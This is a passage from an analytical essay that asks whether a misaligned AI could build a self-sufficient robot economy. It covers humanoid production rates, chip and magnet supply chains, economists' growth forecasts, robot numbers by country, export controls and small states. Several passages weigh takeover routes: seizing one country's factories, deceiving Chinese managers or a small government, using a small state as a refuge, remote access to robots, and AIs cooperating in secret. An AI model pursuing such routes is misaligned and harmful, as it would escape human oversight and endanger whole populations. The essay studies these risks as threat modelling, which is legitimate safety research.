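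If demand for humanoids exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making the 9 million robots in the middle estimate would then take another three to six years at the clearly achievable rate, or one or two at the plausible rate. Someone would first have to invent a humanoid worth buying. The figures assume that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots, so this stage doesn't depend on Binder's self-copying economy.

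Scarce chipmaking equipment could be harder to overcome, and Binder's method is poorly suited to detecting it, since a model with 71 industries cannot show a shortage of one machine that only ASML makes. The first part of the series uses finer data, but it also treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that American industry could make whatever it now imports by much the same methods. Semiconductors are a small enough part of the total that doubling their cost would hardly matter. But spending more might not get extreme ultraviolet machines built any faster if their suppliers need years to train staff and expand. An AI could fall back on older chips, but it would need more of them and more electricity.

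### Fuel, copper and permits

Cheap oil would run out early. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. That would give people good reason to stop, but a misaligned AI might not care as long as its machines could work in the hotter climate.

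If the economy ran on electricity from solar panels and batteries instead, its doubling time would rise from 11 to 18 months, assuming plants run as they would in a wartime emergency and ignoring delays and consumption. With nuclear power, it would be 17 months. The solar figure is somewhat optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, though the factories are supposed to run all night.

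Metals matter less, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is harder to supply, because doubling the amount in use would mean mining about as much as people have mined in all of history. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, miners would be approaching ores with around 0.1 per cent copper. Below that grade, the copper is mostly held within the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors, though they would be somewhat bulkier. An AI whose only goal was to survive would not need an economy ten times the size of today's.

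Permits could cause longer delays than construction. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, far less than the roughly five years that a new American generator waits for a grid connection. The faster estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* leave out regulatory time. They also leave out the waiting lists for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that a queue does not make a turbine take longer to build. Leaving out the lists is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but in the first few years buyers would still have to wait.

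In the one-industry example, a five-year delay on every new plant would lengthen the doubling time from 1.4 to 3.6 years. Output would still grow by about 21 per cent a year, faster than any large economy has ever sustained. Permit delays could therefore slow an industrial explosion considerably, but governments would have to refuse permits to stop one. Binder, like Shulman, doubts that every country would refuse.

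### Work that still needs people

The most serious economic objection is that machines might be unable to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links", because a shortage of one limits the output of everything else. Suppose production requires two equally important tasks, and total output Y depends on the amount of each in this way:

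1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂.

If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 1, output is one half. If a machine then does an infinite amount of the first task, output only doubles, to 1. Raising it further requires doing more of the second task.

Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to American data since 1950. They find that 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. But when they project the historical pattern forward, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In their most extreme case, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only in about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the dates deserve less confidence than the mechanism.

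Binder replies that people who lose other jobs can move to the tasks that remain. If people still do one task in 20, this allows twentyfold growth, or more than four doublings. Jones and Tonetti also let workers move, so the disagreement is mainly about timing. They expect automation to spread gradually, with plenty of human work left for decades, while Binder starts counting when automation is complete or nearly so.

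Many of the weak links in an ordinary economy would not matter to an AI. A shortage of nurses or teachers makes people's lives worse without reducing the number of robots a factory can make. The tasks that could hold back a robot economy are narrower, such as routing cables or reaching a connector behind a panel, and whether robots can do them depends on how good their bodies become.

A robot industry could also grow fast without being self-sufficient. An economy that grew twentyfold by having robots do 95 per cent of the work would have an enormous number of them, but it would still stop if the people doing the other 5 per cent left. An AI that wanted to survive alone would gain far more from automating the last task than from doubling the economy again.

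### Why most economists expect slow growth

Economists forecast economic growth far below an annual doubling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Chicago Fed's summary, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5 per cent. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 per cent over the medium term.

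The economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 even if AI improves extremely rapidly by 2030, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years. Jones and Tonetti cite a more cautious 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a response by Aghion and Bunel that raised the figure to 0.7.

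Economists and Binder measure different things, which could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of twenty. Economists forecast GDP, which counts haircuts and legal advice at their market prices. Binder counts physical output, and if robots made steel and machinery very cheap, a huge increase in both might raise GDP by much less.

The rest comes mostly from the assumption about automation. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many tasks, which on Jones and Tonetti's reasoning is very different from surpassing them at every task. Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and accepts that this forecast may be right. But economists could expect full automation and still doubt that investors and governments would build the new economy as fast as the input-output tables allow. An Effective Altruism Forum user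 who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

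## Which countries' industries matter most

Binder's main calculation uses American data, but China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and most of the advanced chips they use come from Taiwan. An AI would therefore get very different machinery depending on which country's industry it gained control of.

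A country's industry could raise the risk in four ways. It might contain many machines that an AI could seize and use for mass harm. It might make enough of its own parts for an AI to keep operating there even if every other country stopped trading with that country. It might expand so fast that people had little time to notice a problem and respond. The country's government or companies might give AI authority over the machines, which would make a takeover easier however many robots there were.

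### Robots by country

Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025. The table gives the IFR's national figures, along with the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2024 from its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% | 166 |
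| United States | About 38,500 | +12% | 6% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% | 1,220 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 4% | 449 |
| India | About 10,500 | +15% | 2% | – |

China had around 2 million robots in use in 2024, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, so Japan had roughly 450,000. The United States has about 12.9 million factory workers, so its robot density implies a stock of about 400,000 robots.

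The IFR used to report a much higher density for China, at 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan. Michael's *China's Robot Density is Overstated* used such figures to calculate how many factory workers the IFR must have assumed. The results roughly matched official employment statistics for the United States and Japan, but not for China. The IFR now uses updated Chinese labour data. At a density of 166, China's two million robots imply about 120 million factory workers, or 60 per robot, compared with about eight in South Korea.

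An AI in China could therefore seize more robot arms than anywhere else, but it would also have far more human work left to replace. Chinese factories also have room for many more robots. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. At those rates, factories there would install 1.6 to 1.8 million more arms between 2026 and 2029. The United States would need more than 40 years to install 1.6 million at its 2025 rate.

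The gap is even wider in the industries that make machines. China's metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44 per cent (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026). American ones installed about 3,000, and much of the American growth that year came from the food industry (The Robot Report, *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*, 2026). Food-packing robots do not help to build more robots. Machinery and metals make up a large part of Binder's self-copying economy, so the 26-fold difference in those industries is a better guide to how fast each country could expand than the 9-fold difference in the totals.

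Chinese companies also make most of the world's humanoids. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will account for nearly 70 per cent of production in 2026, while Koetsier put its share of recent shipments at 95 per cent. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a government five-year plan that puts robots at the centre of the country's industry until 2030, and that thousands of regional and sectoral plans must follow. The plan projects that humanoids will become commercial only towards the end of that period.

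### Who makes the parts

Counts of finished robots make any one country look more independent than it is. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A typical actuator contains a motor, gears, bearings, a sensor that measures the joint's position, and electronics that control the current. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

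The percentages for robot parts in the table are shares of manufacturing capacity from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* (2026).

| Part | Main countries | Notable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China 90%, Japan 3%, United States 3% | – |
| Precision bearings | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | – |
| Position sensors | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | – |
| Motor control electronics | China 30%, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | – |
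| Compact precision gears | Japan, with China catching up | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco, Leaderdrive |
| Battery cells | China, South Korea, Japan | CATL, LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI, Panasonic |
| Controllers | Israel, United States, Germany | Elmo, Novanta, Synapticon |
| The robot's own AI computer | Designed in the United States, made in Asia | Nvidia |
| Chips for large AI models | Taiwan, with memory from South Korea and the United States | TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
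| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML |

China's position is strongest in magnets. Magnets made with rare-earth metals let a small motor produce a lot of force. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected production of Optimus. Induction motors use electromagnets instead, but they are heavier for the same force. The extra weight hardly matters in a lathe or a conveyor belt, but a humanoid has to carry dozens of motors. A country without Chinese magnets would therefore have much more trouble making humanoids than fixed machines.

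Japan's strength in gears could matter just as much, because Denain and Rivière found that precision reducers would be the tightest limit on a sudden expansion. McKinsey adds that making the most compact kind requires special tooling, measuring equipment and long tests, so suppliers cannot add capacity quickly. It finds that even fewer companies supply planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull. The Swedish company SKF is one of the main suppliers.

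Gear makers also need machines to cut and grind the gears. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025. American companies build many ordinary machines, but the country imports the most precise ones, and Sun could not confirm that anyone there makes grinders for small gears in volume. An American company might therefore need imported grinders to make its own robot gears.

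Some robot makers also have foreign owners. The German robot maker Kuka belongs to Midea, a Chinese company, and Japan's SoftBank has agreed to buy the robotics division of Swiss-based ABB. An AI that managed production for one of these groups could have access to factories in several countries without any influence over their governments.

### Could one country do it alone?

No country can currently make both good robots and the most advanced AI chips without imports.

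China is closest on the robot side. Chinese suppliers' share of the robots installed in China rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, then fell to 55 per cent. Foreign companies still supplied about 159,000 of the robots China installed in 2025, four times as many as the United States installed in total, though they made some of them in Chinese factories.

China's bigger gap is in chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese fabs have made fairly advanced processors with ASML's older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and produces more defects. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. Even if the prototype succeeds, China will still be a long way from having a fleet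 of reliable machines.

The United States has the opposite problem. It designs the leading AI processors, and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but the fabs there use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American robot makers need Chinese magnets and Japanese gears. The Netherlands could not make ASML's machines alone either, because their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and their light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

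Japan may have the best balance of skills. It makes motors, gears, bearings, batteries, machine tools, silicon wafers and many of the chemicals and machines that chip plants use. But it doesn't make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it imports most of its fuel and metal ores, so a blockade would hurt it quickly.

China would be the most plausible place for an AI that could manage with older chips. The country already has the mines, smelters, power stations and machinery makers. Chinese companies also make lithography machines, though their established models produce chips comparable to the best of about 2004. An AI might run on its stock of modern processors while it improved the lithography machines.

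All of this matters mainly to an AI that controls one country while people control the others. If everyone were dead, nobody would enforce a blockade, and an AI with enough robots could ship Japanese gears or Dutch lithography machines wherever it needed them. The world's industries together already make everything the AI would need. Its difficulty would be getting robots to the countries where those industries are, since most of the robots would be in China.

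### Restrictions since 2025

Governments have been using these dependencies against one another. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the strongest magnets. Shortages appeared within weeks, and in May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licence requirement still applies.

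That October China announced much broader controls, which would have covered five more rare earths, some lithium-battery technology and foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. It suspended them in November after President Trump met President Xi. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. China has also suspended its 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that this suspension ends on 27 January and that sales to American military buyers are still banned.

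The United States has concentrated on robots and AI chips. In June 2026 the Defense Department put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. A month later the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made humanoids, four-legged robots and the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Almost every electronic device needs this approval to be sold in the country (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). Officials feared that a hostile power could connect to the machines from abroad to spy or switch them off. RAND's researchers have also warned about Chinese suppliers. A misaligned AI could use the same connections.

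In October Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proclamation imposed no tariffs but gave officials 180 days to negotiate with other countries. The White House admitted that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, so tariffs would at first make it more expensive to build an American robot industry.

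The latest American rules limit sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and set new licence requirements for five other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). They also restrict remote use of the chips (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

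These measures keep Chinese robots out of American buildings and American chips out of Chinese data centres, which makes it harder for one AI to get both, though none of them was aimed at a misaligned AI. But they also give each government a reason to have everything made at home. If both governments succeeded, an AI that controlled either country would need much less from the rest of the world.

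### The countries compared

| Countries | Machines to seize | Ability to run alone | Speed of expansion | Control given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Most: about 2 million arms and most new humanoids | Closest, if older chips will do | Fastest: most new robots, and its machinery industry is automating rapidly | National plan promotes AI in factories, but says little about how much authority AI will have |
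| United States | About 400,000 arms, plus many drones and some driverless cars | Poor: needs foreign magnets, gears and machine tools | Slow at first, though investors have a lot of money | Leading AI companies already rely on AI to write software |
| Taiwan and the Netherlands | Few by world standards | Very poor: both depend on imported materials and equipment | Slow: fabs and lithography machines take a long time to build | Decisions at TSMC and ASML would matter most |
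| Japan, South Korea and Germany | Many arms, but few mobile robots | Strong in parts, weak in fuel and raw materials | Skilled suppliers, but robot installations fell in 2025 | Heavy automation, mostly with fixed programs |

The differences between countries in the first column matter less than they appear to. Any large industrial country has enough machines for an attack like Ukraine's on the Russian airbases, and China's extra million or so fixed arms would add very little to an AI's capacity for mass harm.

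The last column probably matters most for takeover and has the weakest evidence. South Korea has the most robots per worker, but an arm that repeats a fixed program gives AI no authority. The IFR expects companies to use AI widely in ordinary industrial robots within five to ten years. Even then, software that helps an arm find a part in a bin would not control what the factory makes. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Delegating that work to AI is more worrying because the code helps produce the next AI.

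The number of robots in a country can matter very little, as in Taiwan and the Netherlands. If TSMC let an AI schedule its production, that AI could influence who got the world's best processors without controlling any humanoid robots. But the AI could not keep the fabs running through a blockade, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

### Robots in China, leading AI in the United States

China's lead could be good news, because a misaligned AI that emerged at an American company would be in a country that installed only 6 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. To use China's factories, it would have to get into Chinese computers or deceive Chinese managers, many of whom would have reasons to distrust American software. Export controls further separate American AI from Chinese factories. Binder mentions that the United States put temporary controls on Anthropic's Claude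 Fable 5 days after its release because it was so good at hacking.

AI crosses borders much more easily than robots do. Stolen model weights fit on a few disks. American language models have already controlled a simulated Unitree humanoid in Artificial Analysis's tests, and many real humanoids run on Nvidia computers. Chinese companies also build capable AI models, and running a copper mine may not require the best model in the world. TrendForce lists AI for robots among the main targets of Chinese state funding, along with motion control and core parts.

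In AI 2027, the separation fails in another way, because the two countries' leading AIs secretly cooperate. If they didn't, two separate industries would be safer than one, because people in the country that still had control could fight back. But two complete industries would also give an AI two places where it might learn to operate without people.

China's lead in robots adds less to the risk today than it might in ten years, because most of its robots cannot do maintenance work and it lacks the best chips. If Chinese companies solve both problems, the country will have nearly everything a self-sufficient AI needs. The United States could also reach that point by building up its robot industry, but it is further away.

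### Small states and head starts

Binder argues that automation would weaken the link between population and military power. A small country with an automated industry would need few workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so it could have far more firepower than a populous country without such an industry. Many countries also have enough raw materials. Timing would matter a great deal. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an otherwise equal rival will produce four times as much.

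A simple formula covers countries of different sizes. Let S be the size of country A's industry divided by the size of country B's at the start. If A begins to automate h years before B and output doubles every d years, then once both are growing, A produces

S × 2^(h/d)

times as much as B. With equal industries, a two-year lead and annual doubling, this gives Binder's factor of four. If countries reinvested only half their output, Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months, and the same lead would be worth a factor of 2.3. During the slow early stage, when electricity supply might take four years to double, it would be worth only 1.4.

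A small country with a hundredth of America's industry would have to double its industry between six and seven times to catch up, even if American industry didn't grow. Binder's argument is much stronger when the rival is a populous country with little industry. A rich small state might overtake such a country after only a few doublings.

It would still depend on foreign suppliers at first, as Singapore does despite having 818 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, second only to South Korea. Nuclear weapons also complicate the comparison, because a country with a few dozen warheads could deter an opponent that made a hundred times as many drones.

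A small state might be more useful to a misaligned AI as a refuge than as a rival to the United States. In Alexey Turchin's scenario, the AI takes over one country first, and a small government has fewer officials to deceive. Even a modest automated industry could then supply replacement parts and protect the AI's servers. Foreign governments would have to decide whether to invade or cut off trade before they knew the country's ruler was no longer in charge.

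Binder's argument that full automation "could make every state a petrostate" applies to countries of any size. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, which has given people some power over them. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, rulers could ignore their citizens, as the rulers of some oil-rich states already do.

Norway, a democracy with enormous oil wealth, is a counterexample, but it had elections, courts and a free press before it found the oil, and its government still needed people to run the country. A fully automated army would be a harder test. A ruler who no longer depended on soldiers would depend on whatever controlled the weapons. If a misaligned AI controlled them, the ruler might be easier to remove than the citizens had been.

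### Would limits just move production?

Like Shulman, Binder expects production to move to wherever governments allow it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a state that allowed them, and that state would collect the profits. Even an agreement between the United States and China would work only if it stopped every other country from importing or developing robots and AI.

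Export controls provide some evidence for this. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in other countries. The rule restricting remote use came four years after the first controls. The controls moved some of the computing abroad, though renting chips is less secure than owning them because the owner can turn them off.

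The IFR says trade policy is also moving factories. It expects this to increase demand for robots, because some of the new plants will be in countries with high wages or too few workers. A limit that drove a factory out of a low-wage country could therefore increase the number of robots worldwide, if the company automated the replacement factory.

How easily production can move to another country depends on what the government limits. Many countries could assemble humanoids from imported parts, so a ban on assembly in one of them would probably achieve little. A ban on selling ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines would be much harder to escape. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do more to slow the growth of advanced AI than a hundred countries that make no important parts, but they would need the United States and Japan to agree, since those countries also supply essential equipment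 and materials.

Magnets and gears would be harder to restrict in this way because car makers, wind-farm builders and ordinary factories need them. AI chips have fewer makers and fewer uses, but a ban on selling them would not stop existing processors from running, and it would give China an even stronger reason to finish its own lithography machines.
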